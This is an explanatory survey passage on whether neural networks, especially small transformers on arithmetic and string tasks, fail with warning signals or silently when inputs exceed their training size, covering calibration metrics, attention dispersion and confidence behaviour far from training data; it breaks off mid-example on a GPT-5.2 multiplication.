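# Do models fail loudly or silently when problem instances outgrow their training size?

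## What counts as a loud or a silent failure?

Size extrapolation means using a machine-learning model on problem instances larger than those in its training data. When size means the length of a sequence, researchers call it length generalization. People do this often because small problems are easy to generate and grade, while the problems they want solved tend to be large. For example, suppose a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has learned to add numbers of up to 20 digits. If someone gives it two 40-digit numbers, it returns a clean string of digits that is the wrong answer, without stopping or printing an error message.

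Theory predicts the specific wrong answer that one kind of transformer will give to sums longer than those it trained on. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed models with absolute position encodings, where each place in the input has its own learned label. They argue that, with unlimited training on n-digit sums, such a model computes (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ), which means it adds the last n digits of each number and drops the rest. If n is 4 and the input is 91234 + 15678, the output is 6912 instead of 106912. Every predicted answer past the training length is off by at least 10ⁿ, but it is still a well-formed number whose final digits are right.

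Whether anyone notices an error depends on what they check. If a model adds two 40-digit numbers and returns a 21-digit answer, someone who pastes it into a spreadsheet has no reason to stop, but someone who counts the digits will catch the error at once because the sum must have at least 40.

The terms "loud" and "silent" failure come mostly from work on classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used "fail silently" for wrong predictions made with high confidence. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasted machine learning with well-designed software, which ideally raises a warning on unexpected input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defined a silent failure as an error that was neither prevented nor detected.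 Any function that outputs a score can serve as the detector once someone sets a threshold.

That suggests definitions with an explicit slot for the detector. A warning signal is anything that people can compute without the right answer and that might show that an answer is wrong. A loud failure is a wrong answer that a stated warning signal flags, at a threshold that does not also flag most correct answers. A silent failure is a wrong answer that passes the stated warning signal and looks like a correct one. So the truncated 40-digit sum is loud if the signal is a digit count, and it may well be silent if the signal is the model's confidence. (Usage varies elsewhere. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers mean nearly the reverse by "silent failure", a system that delivers no output at all, and researchers who study agents often mean a claim of success that the agent's environment contradicts.)

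### Training size and the checked range

A model's training size is the largest size in its training data. This can differ a lot from its checked range, the sizes at which people have compared its answers with known correct ones. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits and some longer ones, counting an answer as right only if every digit matched. Models with older position encodings did badly beyond 20 digits. Models with the team's "Abacus" embeddings, which give digits of the same place value the same position label, reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits, so an input larger than the training size is not in itself a failure.

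Success at small sizes also doesn't show whether a model will succeed at larger ones. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten training runs on sums of up to 40 digits. All ten reached nearly zero training loss, yet their accuracy on longer sums differed widely. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), plain text models with high accuracy within their training length often failed sharply when tested only one to four digits past it.

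"Size" can mean the number of digits or tokens in the input, the number of steps in a chain of inference, the number of nodes in a graph, or the number of dependent actions an agent must complete (its horizon). One problem can have more than one size. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. With Abacus embeddings, a model got 69% of lists right when the numbers grew to 30 digits, but only 10% when the lists grew to 30 numbers. With an older encoding called FIRE, the figures were 55% and 21%. Abacus therefore did better on longer numbers and FIRE did better on longer lists, so anyone claiming that a model "works up to size N" needs to say which size they mean.

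### Where a warning could come from

People can look for a warning in the model's confidence, in its outward behaviour, or in its internal state.

Confidence usually starts from the softmax function. For each option k the network computes a raw score zₖ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these is the softmax confidence. In a language model the options are tokens, the word fragments or digit groups that it outputs one at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. That product is a poor signal when sizes vary, because it shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has probability 0.99, an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.82, one of 40 tokens gets 0.67 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.37, even if all three are correct. *Confidence over Time* (2026) describes this as a severe length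 bias. A fixed threshold on the product would flag large instances whether or not their answers were correct.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) compared three other ways to measure a language model's confidence, using arithmetic problems and GPT-3, an early large language model: the probability of the answer, the probability of the word "True" after the answer, and a percentage that the model writes out. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the last two on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of question. Written percentages had the smallest squared error on questions with several valid answers (22.0, against 37.4 for answer probability and 33.7 for "True") but the largest on multiplication and division (15.5, against 10.4 and 11.7). Written reasoning also complicates the use of token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration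 in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token probability of a final "C" mostly reflects that sentence.

Behavioural signals need no access to probabilities. An answer may be malformed or too short, the model may refuse, or it may fail to stop. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave sums of 1 to 100 digits to a set of 2025-era models that included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the wrong answers ran to thousands of digits, which anybody can spot, because a sum has at most one digit more than the longer of the two numbers. Many others contained a slip in carrying that put a digit off by one, and the form of such an answer gives nothing away. (When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, most of the errors went away.)

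The internal state is harder to examine, since customers of a commercial model rarely have access to it, but it can hold information that the confidence score omits. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied image classifiers that accept a prediction when softmax confidence clears a threshold and abstain otherwise. One of their networks represents an image by 768 internal features, and around any given image, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions leave the confidence essentially unchanged. Shin and Kim measured how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation, and combined that distance with the confidence. The combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, though the gains were small wherever confidence was already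 a good guide. The tests used photographs rather than oversized problems, so the result supports only the general point that an error can pass the confidence check and still leave a trace in the network's internal state.

### How to score a warning signal

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this, they sort n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

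ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Michael and colleagues found that eleven language models had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence fell less than the chance of being right as the task got harder. If the same is true of instance size, which these questions did not vary, overconfidence should grow as instances get larger.

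AUROC measures how well a signal ranks answers. It is the chance that the signal scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A signal can rank well even if it is badly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91% even though the noise contained no digits. On real digits, the same classifier had an average confidence of 86% when it was wrong. But its correct answers usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling right from wrong was 0.97.

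A model's confidence can also be well calibrated without helping to identify its errors. For example, if a model gets 40% of oversized instances right and attaches 40% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that some techniques with low ECE predict failures weakly, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that better calibration did not necessarily improve detection of wrong answers.

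AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a user has to pick one. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 oversized instances, 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. Its users flag every answer below a chosen confidence threshold, including 450 of the wrong answers and 60 of the correct ones.

| Rule (invented figures) | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Wrong share of accepted answers |
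|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 150 of 600 (25%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 150 of 490 (31%) |
| Flag everything | 0 of 600 (0%) | 400 of 400 (100%) | none accepted |
| Flag nothing | 600 of 600 (100%) | 0 of 400 (0%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

By the definitions above, the threshold makes 450 failures loud and leaves 150 silent. Both error rates matter. A rule that flags every large input misses no errors, but it is useless because it also rejects all 400 correct answers. A detector of unusual inputs does nearly the same, since every oversized instance is unusual by construction. Jaeger and colleagues object to testing detectors on whether they spot unusual inputs when their stated purpose is to spot wrong answers. Under size extrapolation, a model can answer almost all of the unusual inputs correctly. On the Abacus models, flagging every 100-digit sum would be wrong up to 99% of the time.

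The last column of the table also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the same signal, which misses 25% of errors and rejects 15% of correct answers, runs on 1,000 small instances of which the model gets 980 right. It misses 5 errors and accepts 833 correct answers, so 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. On the oversized instances the figure is 31%, because the model makes many more errors there. This comparison is favorable to the signal because it assumes the same error rates at both sizes. Users can only tune a threshold inside the checked range, and nothing guarantees that its error rates hold outside it.

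Mixing sizes in one test can also make a signal look more useful than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, output length alone was a strong behavioural signal, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. (Part of the effect may come from grading, since the grader marked answers it could not match to an offered option as wrong, and those tended to be longer.) But in a test that pools 10-digit sums, nearly all right, with 60-digit sums, nearly all wrong, anything that grows with the number of digits will get a high AUROC, including the number of digits itself. Someone trying to tell which of their 60-digit answers are right needs to know the AUROC among instances of the same size.

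### Visible and hidden size

The number of digits in a sum is easy to see before a model attempts it, but the number of columns a carry has to cross is much less obvious. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) separates the two by fixing both numbers at 32 digits, so that every input has the same visible size, and varying only the length of the carry chain. It tested masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. One of them lost accuracy on long chains when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and recovered when it had to start from the units digit.

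Random tests rarely cover much of this hidden size, the length of the carry chain. A column passes an incoming carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits, so a given run of w columns all do so with probability 10⁻ʷ. A tester could grade thousands of random 32-digit sums and rarely see a chain of even six columns at any particular place. The test would then cover sums of 32 digits but carry chains of perhaps only five or six columns. Xu and colleagues derive an extreme version for transformers with relative position encodings, which represent the distances between digits instead of their absolute places. Such a model, trained on n-digit sums, should handle longer ones unless a carry has to travel further than it did in training. For random inputs, the probability of that is below 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹. If n is 20, random testing would almost certainly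 miss the flaw, but adding 1 to a number made of 40 nines would expose it.

Outside arithmetic, the size of a problem is often hidden. A theorem stated in one line may have a proof of three steps or three hundred, and nobody knows which until someone finds a proof. The number of steps an agent needs often becomes clear only as it works. If users can see a problem's size, they have a crude protection even without a warning signal, because they can refuse inputs beyond the checked range. Silent failures are most dangerous when size is hidden, because users can't tell that they have left that range and can only be warned by the model's confidence, behaviour or internal state.

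## Why do networks break on larger inputs, and does their confidence fall when they do?

Researchers have worked out several reasons why networks fail on inputs larger than those they trained on, but these reasons lead to conflicting predictions about whether confidence should rise or fall. If confidence always fell on inputs unlike the training data, as many people would expect, most errors on oversized inputs would be loud, because a confidence threshold would catch them.

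### Attention spreads thin

Besides producing the confidence at a transformer's output, softmax also works inside the network, in the attention heads, the components that gather information from different parts of the input. For each of n items, a head computes a relevance score eₖ, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

αₖ = exp(eₖ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/θ)

Here θ is a positive number called the temperature, usually 1. The head represents each item by a value vector and outputs the weighted average of these vectors. To pick out a single item, such as the largest number in a list, it has to put nearly all the weight on that item.

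Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a head cannot keep this up as the list grows. Suppose every score lies between m and M, and call the spread δ = M − m. The numerator is then at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ). It follows that

αₖ ≤ (1/n) exp(δ/θ)

The same reasoning gives a lower bound of (1/n) exp(−δ/θ), so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, an effect called softmax dispersion. For example, if θ is 1 and one item scores 5 above all the others, which are tied, that item's weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148.

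| Number of items | Weight on the top item |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

The top item still gets 148 times the weight of any other item, but there are so many others that together they swamp it.

The lemma applies only if the scores are bounded. Veličković and colleagues showed that a transformer's scores are bounded if its tokens come from a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so dispersion must eventually set in. The input length at which it does grows exponentially with the spread of the scores. When the team fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open models, the average spread across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, so a lead of 5 is realistic. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78. A head that gave one item a lead of 14.78 over every other would still put half its weight on that item among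 2.6 million items. Some heads may therefore stay sharp at any length people use.

To measure the effect on accuracy, the team trained a small model with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the model had to output the class of the item with the highest priority. It got 98.6% right at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would get 10%. Part of the drop is probably because the top two priorities lie closer together in larger sets (on average 1/17 apart among 16 items and 1/16,385 apart among 16,384), which also narrows the gap between their attention scores. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the top-scoring item, but in large sets that is sometimes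 the wrong item.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, and a low attention weight is not the same as a low output probability. But one of the proofs bears on confidence. If a model must report the highest value in a set with one high-value item, a, and many copies of a lower-value item, b, the attention weight on a eventually falls below the smallest difference that the computer's number format can register as the set grows. The head's output is then identical to its output for a set of only b's. The later layers receive the same vector in both cases, so a model that correctly and confidently answers b for a set of only b's will answer b just as confidently when the set also contains a.

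No signal computed after the attention head would reveal that error. Someone reading the attention weights would see that no item received much weight, but that is also true of the large sets the model gets right.

A related effect appears when the items vary. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proves that the variance of each component of a head's output across inputs goes to zero as the inputs get longer, because averages of many independent draws all come out about the same. The proof assumes that tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and that their value vectors average to zero. If the standard deviation falls as N^(−0.5), going from 16 tokens to 16,384 cuts it by a factor of 32.

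Li and colleagues measured roughly that rate in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, when they fed it random tokens and removed the position information. The decline was still obvious with real sentences, even though they violate the independence assumption. In a toy task much like the one above, the accuracy of a model trained on up to 16 items fell from 99.6% at 16 items to 20.8% at 16,384.

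The most direct prediction from vanishing variance is that long inputs will all produce nearly the same vector, so the model will give them nearly the same answer with nearly the same confidence. That confidence could be high or low. Smaller variations in the features may translate into smaller differences between output scores, which would lower it. However, most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales a vector of features to a standard size. When Li and colleagues placed this step right after attention, the overall mean and variance of the features held steadier and accuracy at 4,096 items rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, but the individual components still bunched around their means. Such a vector has an ordinary size but carries little information about the input, so normalization could well remove a drop in confidence without removing the error.

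### Confidence far from the training data

According to a well-known argument, confidence should go up. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

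Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a ray. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ for some fixed vector vₖ and constant aₖ, and its lead over class j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

If no two classes share the same vector v, the lead grows linearly with α for almost every x. Softmax exponentiates the lead, so confidence in the winning class tends to 1. For example, with two classes and a lead equal to α, confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

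The argument doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it applies to right and wrong predictions alike. Hein and colleagues note that dividing all the scores by a fixed temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, won't detect these cases, because the top score's lead still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either. However, they proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a training example, approach equal confidence in all classes far from the data.

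Many current transformers use smoother units such as GELU instead of ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested whether this matters by training small GELU networks to compute x² on inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that interval, the outputs of 14 out of 15 networks grew without limit in both directions, along nearly straight lines. At x = 200, one such network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. These networks predicted numbers, not classes, but class scores that grew the same way would also drive confidence to 1.

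High confidence far from the data can be justified. A network that picks the larger of two numbers should be more certain when they are a million apart than when they are one apart. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point with the absolute value function, which a ReLU network can represent exactly and therefore extend correctly to any distance. But the confidence looks the same when the straight-line continuation is wrong.

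The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image is very far out along a ray, and Hein and colleagues say their result doesn't directly apply to images. It doesn't directly apply to long sums either, because each digit stays between 0 and 9 no matter how many digits there are.

### Reverting to the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted toward a constant, and the constant was close to the best guess that a network could make without looking at the input at all. Formally, this best constant is the fixed output f that minimizes the average training loss:

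f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

For an ordinary classifier, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence would fall toward 10%, and a threshold would easily catch the drop.

The evidence covers eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. For each test set, the team trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples, and used the classifier's success to measure how unfamiliar the test set was. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the network's predictions were to f*. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a standard deviation, and the standard deviation grew, as it should if they were falling back on the spread of the training labels, so the effect isn't just that outputs get smaller.

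Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the size of the features. A trained network's weights respond mainly to the few directions that mattered in training. Features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants added at each layer. The output computed from the biases alone closely matched f*.

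How far does this carry over to larger problem instances? The shifts in these tests were corrupted images, changes of artistic style, new subgroups and new populations, and none of them was a change in size. The theoretical analysis assumes inputs of bounded length in the geometric sense, which rules out Hein's rays. There were also exceptions. Images altered on purpose to fool the network moved its predictions away from the constant, and so did speckled noise on photographs of faces in a network that predicted age. (Perhaps it took the speckles for wrinkles.)

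The evidence for transformers is weaker than the headline suggests, since it comes from one model on one dataset of Amazon reviews. To make the shift stronger, the team kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Errors tend to come with lower confidence even on ordinary data, as they did for the handwritten digits in the previous section, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions toward the constant.

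Reversion doesn't always mean low confidence. If 95% of the training examples are labeled "no", the best constant guess is "no" with 95% confidence. A network that reverts to this guess will miss the rare "yes" cases while its confidence stays at 95%.

A fall in confidence makes a difference only if the system is designed to respond to it. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class image problem: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction, which ignores the image, is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier, for which abstaining was never the right label in training, almost never abstained.

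Rocha and colleagues think each account is right under different conditions. Outputs keep growing when nothing bounds them, but settle on a constant when normalization limits the features and the input has many dimensions. They add that a plausible constant may be more dangerous, because a huge number at least looks suspicious.

### More elements or larger numbers?

Larger problem instances usually have more elements, but the elements are no bigger. Whether such an input moves outward along a ray depends on how the network combines its elements, mainly by summing or averaging them.

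*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of models that accept inputs of any size. The theory starts with a choice of which small and large inputs count as equivalent. Padding with zeros matches (3, 5) with (3, 5, 0, 0), which keeps the sum at 8 but lowers the mean from 4 to 2. Duplicating every element matches (3, 5) with (3, 3, 5, 5), which keeps the mean at 4 but doubles the sum to 16. Under the theory, a model transfers across sizes if its outputs for matched inputs are consistent and its output changes continuously with its input, using a measure of distance that fits the chosen matching.

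Suppose, as an invented example, that a network answers yes or no about a set, and that each element adds 0.2 on average to the lead of "yes" over "no". If the network sums these contributions, ten elements give a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, while a hundred give a lead of 20 and a confidence within a few billionths of 1. The summed features are ten times further out along a ray, so Hein's argument applies to the layers after the sum. Even if the contributions are independent and cancel on average, the size of their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of elements, so the network still becomes more confident, but chance determines which answer it favors. If the network instead averages the contributions and multiplies by 10, so that ten elements still give a lead of 2, a hundred typical elements also give a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88.

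Either behavior can be right. If the elements are independent pieces of evidence about one question, confidence should rise as they accumulate, as it does with summing. But if they largely repeat each other, summing counts the same evidence many times.

Averaging can cause a different kind of silent failure. If the task is to decide whether the numbers in a set total more than 10, the right answer is no for (3, 5) and yes for (3, 3, 5, 5). A network that receives only the average must give both sets the same answer with the same confidence. If it learned the task on pairs and confidently answers no for the first set, it will be just as confident in that wrong answer for the second. Levin and colleagues stress that the matching has to fit the task, and here duplication doesn't fit because it changes the correct answer.

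Attention is a form of averaging, since its weights add up to one. A head's output therefore stays within the range spanned by its value vectors, however many tokens it receives. Under the assumptions of Veličković and colleagues, this keeps the later layers within fixed limits too, so adding tokens cannot by itself make a transformer's scores grow without limit. The limits may still be wide enough to allow a confidence of 0.999.

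That makes Kang's account a better fit than Hein's for transformers on longer inputs, but only in part. Vanishing variance also drives the features toward a constant. In Kang's experiments the constant gave low confidence because the features shrank and the biases took over, whereas an average over many tokens settles on whatever the average token looks like. If that vector happens to be near zero, the biases will dominate and confidence may fall toward the label frequencies. If it isn't, nothing in the training on short inputs determines how confident the later layers will be. (Networks that process graphs may sum or average, and a later section looks at their calibration on larger graphs.)

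### Confident errors on longer chains

In the cases so far, the input itself got longer or more extreme. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a task where neither happens. The task is transitive inference: given that X implies Y and Y implies Z, decide whether X implies Z. The symbols form B separate branches of D symbols each, and every symbol implies all the later ones in its own branch. The model receives two symbols and has to decide at once whether the first implies the second. In half of the examples, the first symbol does imply the second. In the other half, the two symbols come from different branches.

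An instance's size is the distance between its two symbols along their branches, which the model never receives directly. The input is always two symbols long, so neither dispersion nor vanishing variance can cause an error here.

Tong and colleagues trained 100 small one-layer transformers on 50 branches of 10 symbols, using only pairs up to 5 steps apart. The models rejected nearly all true relations at longer distances and gave them strongly negative scores. In a yes-or-no model, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−y)) for a score y, so a score of −5 would mean 99.3% confidence in the wrong answer.

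Their explanation starts from the margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Training tends to push a network toward weights that make the margin on its training examples large. In these models, both symbols get about equal attention, so the score simplifies to a sum over hidden units (leaving out a constant factor):

y = Σᵢ rᵢ max(0, cᵢ(p) + cᵢ(q))

Here p and q are the two symbols, cᵢ(p) is a number that unit i has learned for symbol p, and rᵢ is the unit's weight in the output. When unit i is active, it pushes the output toward "yes" if rᵢ is positive and toward "no" if rᵢ is negative.

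A "yes" unit has the largest margin when it gives all the symbols in a branch the same sign, with half the branches positive and half negative. It is then strongly active only when both symbols come from positive branches, which is more likely for a same-branch pair than for a mixed pair. Because the sign is the same along the whole branch, these units work as well at distance 9 as at distance 2.

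A "no" unit must be active on pairs from different branches and inactive on pairs from the same branch. To be active, it needs some positive numbers in each branch. But training penalizes two positive numbers in one branch only if their symbols are close enough to appear together in a training example (here, within 5 steps).

For example, a simplified "no" unit might assign +1 to the first and last symbols of each 10-symbol branch and −1 to the eight in between. For true pairs up to 5 steps apart, the two numbers add up to 0 or −2, so the unit correctly stays off. For the first symbols of two different branches, they add up to 2, so it correctly pushes toward "no". But they also add up to 2 for the first and last symbols of the same branch, so the unit pushes toward "no" on a true relation, an error that no training example penalized. Other "no" units can place their positive numbers at other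 positions more than 5 steps apart, so together the units cover the longer distances.

This is worse than a lack of training at long distances, which might have left the scores near zero. The training that made the model good at rejecting false relations also made it strongly reject distant true ones. More branches make this worse because each symbol then has more partners in other branches. Tong and colleagues estimate that this lowers the scores roughly in proportion to the number of branches, B. If the variance of the scores stays fixed, the share of distant true relations that the model accepts should fall as 1/B², and in their experiments it fell at about that rate for large distances. By the same estimate, confidence in the wrong answer grows with B.

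The problem disappeared with a different output format, in which the model listed every other symbol in the second symbol's branch before it answered. It then only had to check whether the first symbol was on the list. These models had no information about position, so the order of the list did not affect them. Any distant pair, together with its list, is therefore a reordering of some training example, and a model that is perfect on the training examples must be perfect at every distance within the branch. However, one matching symbol is harder to detect in an average over a longer list. To keep training accuracy high, the network's width had to grow with the square of the branch length, compared with linear growth for the version that answered directly.

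The models are tiny and the analysis makes strong simplifications, such as numbers of equal size for all symbols. Tong and colleagues don't offer it as an account of how large language models work. But together with the overlooked item in Veličković's proof, it rules out any general law that errors on larger inputs come with low confidence. The errors don't have to come with high confidence either, since nothing prevents a network from settling on an uncertain constant. People therefore have to measure whether confidence gives any warning for each model and task, using oversized instances whose answers they can work out some other way.

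## What do wrong answers look like when numbers and strings get longer?

An ordinary program can work out the right answer at any size for arithmetic and for simple string tasks, such as copying a word or counting the ones in a row of bits. This makes these tasks convenient for such measurements, so researchers have trained many small transformers on short numbers and strings and tested them on longer ones.

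### From 20 bits to 100 digits

In an early study, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google language models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The models did well on strings of the trained lengths (up to about 20 bits) and badly on longer ones. The largest model, with 64 billion parameters, struggled about as much as the smallest, with 244 million.

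In a second version of the task, every string had 30 bits and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% inside that range and no better than guessing outside it. When a string had far more ones than zeros, or far fewer, the model tended to give the same answer whether the number of ones was even or odd, so its accuracy jumped between 0% and nearly 100% from one count to the next. A tester who tried only even counts, or only odd ones, could have seen an almost perfect score. The output itself didn't reveal the errors either, because a wrong 0 looks the same as a correct one.

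Anil and colleagues also trained models to write the running parity after each bit before answering, but this didn't help much. On longer strings, even the first few steps went wrong, although a short string needs exactly the same steps. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked best on parity. After seeing solutions for sequences of about four coin flips, a model with 128 billion parameters could write out solutions for 20 flips with accuracy well above chance.

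Two years later, the best of ten runs in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right after training on sums of up to 40 digits. The model output its answer in reverse, starting with the units, so that each digit depended only on two input digits and a carry. Each digit also came with a letter marking its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here in the usual order). Longer training sums helped more than proportionally. Models trained on up to 10 digits didn't extrapolate at all, while those trained on up to 20 handled sums of up to 25 digits, and those trained on up to 30 handled up to 45. The ten runs differed only in their random starting weights, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect.

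More recent methods go further. The Abacus embeddings of McLeish and colleagues extended models from 20 digits to 100. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) extended an ordinary transformer from 16 digits to 100 by training it on its own answers, as explained below.

### Too few symbols, or too many

The easiest errors to spot are answers of the wrong length. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on four-letter strings. One task was to move each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then move the first letter to the end. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, the first step gives VTYYD and the second gives TYYDV. The model answered TYYV, leaving out the D.

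The models got every four-letter string right and every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. Zhao and colleagues also measured edit distance, the share of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. It averaged 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.33 for inputs of two, three, five and six letters. Those are almost exactly the values one would get if every answer were four letters long and otherwise correct (a five-letter answer with one letter missing, for example, has a distance of 1/5). If so, the failure is loud, because comparing the lengths of the answer and the input would flag practically every error and no correct answer.

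A language model ends its answer by outputting a stop symbol, which it learns to predict like any other token. If all the training answers are short, the stop symbol never appears late in the sequence, and the model may learn to output it only at the positions where it appeared in training, which makes it stop in the wrong place on longer problems. Anil and colleagues tested whether this explained their models' failures by padding the strings to the same number of tokens. Accuracy improved, but the models still did much worse on longer problems. The researchers attributed most of the failure to distractors, the irrelevant bits that a model has to ignore while it looks for the relevant one.

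How models fail at addition depends on the position encoding. With FIRE, the encoding behind the 100-digit result, models mostly wrote answers of the right length. With the other encodings, they got the start or end of a sum wrong and stopped too early.

Lee and colleagues use the sum 85513 + 68719 = 154232 as an example. In reverse order, the model should output 2, 3, 2, 4, 5, 1. If it stops one symbol early, the answer reads 54232. A digit count wouldn't flag this error, because two five-digit numbers can have a five-digit sum. Comparing the answer with the inputs would, because 54232 is less than 85513 and a sum of positive numbers can't be less than either of them. This comparison always catches a lost leading 1.

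Overlong answers are less common in these small models, though Zhao's models gave them whenever the input was shorter than four letters. Bie and colleagues got more extreme ones, with thousands of digits, from commercial models, but both kinds are easy to catch.

When the task doesn't fix the length of the output, length can also help show whether an answer is right. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studied multiplication models trained on a mix of bare answers and fully worked ones. Such a model can end up producing both short guesses, which are almost never right, and long workings, which almost always are. Anyone could tell these apart by length alone, but the test used numbers of the same size as those in training, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for longer numbers.

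### The right length and the wrong digits

Other errors don't change the length of the answer. On 100-digit sums, more than 90% of the FIRE models' wrong answers had a single wrong digit, excluding two runs that got almost nothing right. Overall, the mistakes were spread evenly along the number. Occasional independent errors would produce this pattern. If a model gets each digit wrong one time in a thousand, it will get about 90% of 100-digit sums right, and about 95% of its wrong answers will have exactly one wrong digit.

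Better position encodings have made errors less frequent but harder to detect. A model with a worse encoding tends to lose digits when it fails, which a simple check can catch. With a better encoding, the wrong answer has the right length and one bad digit somewhere in the middle.

Larger models make similar mistakes. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 127 × 82, with instructions to return only the integer. The correct working is:

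| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 127 × 2 | 254 |
| 127 × 80 | 10160 |
| Sum | 10414 |

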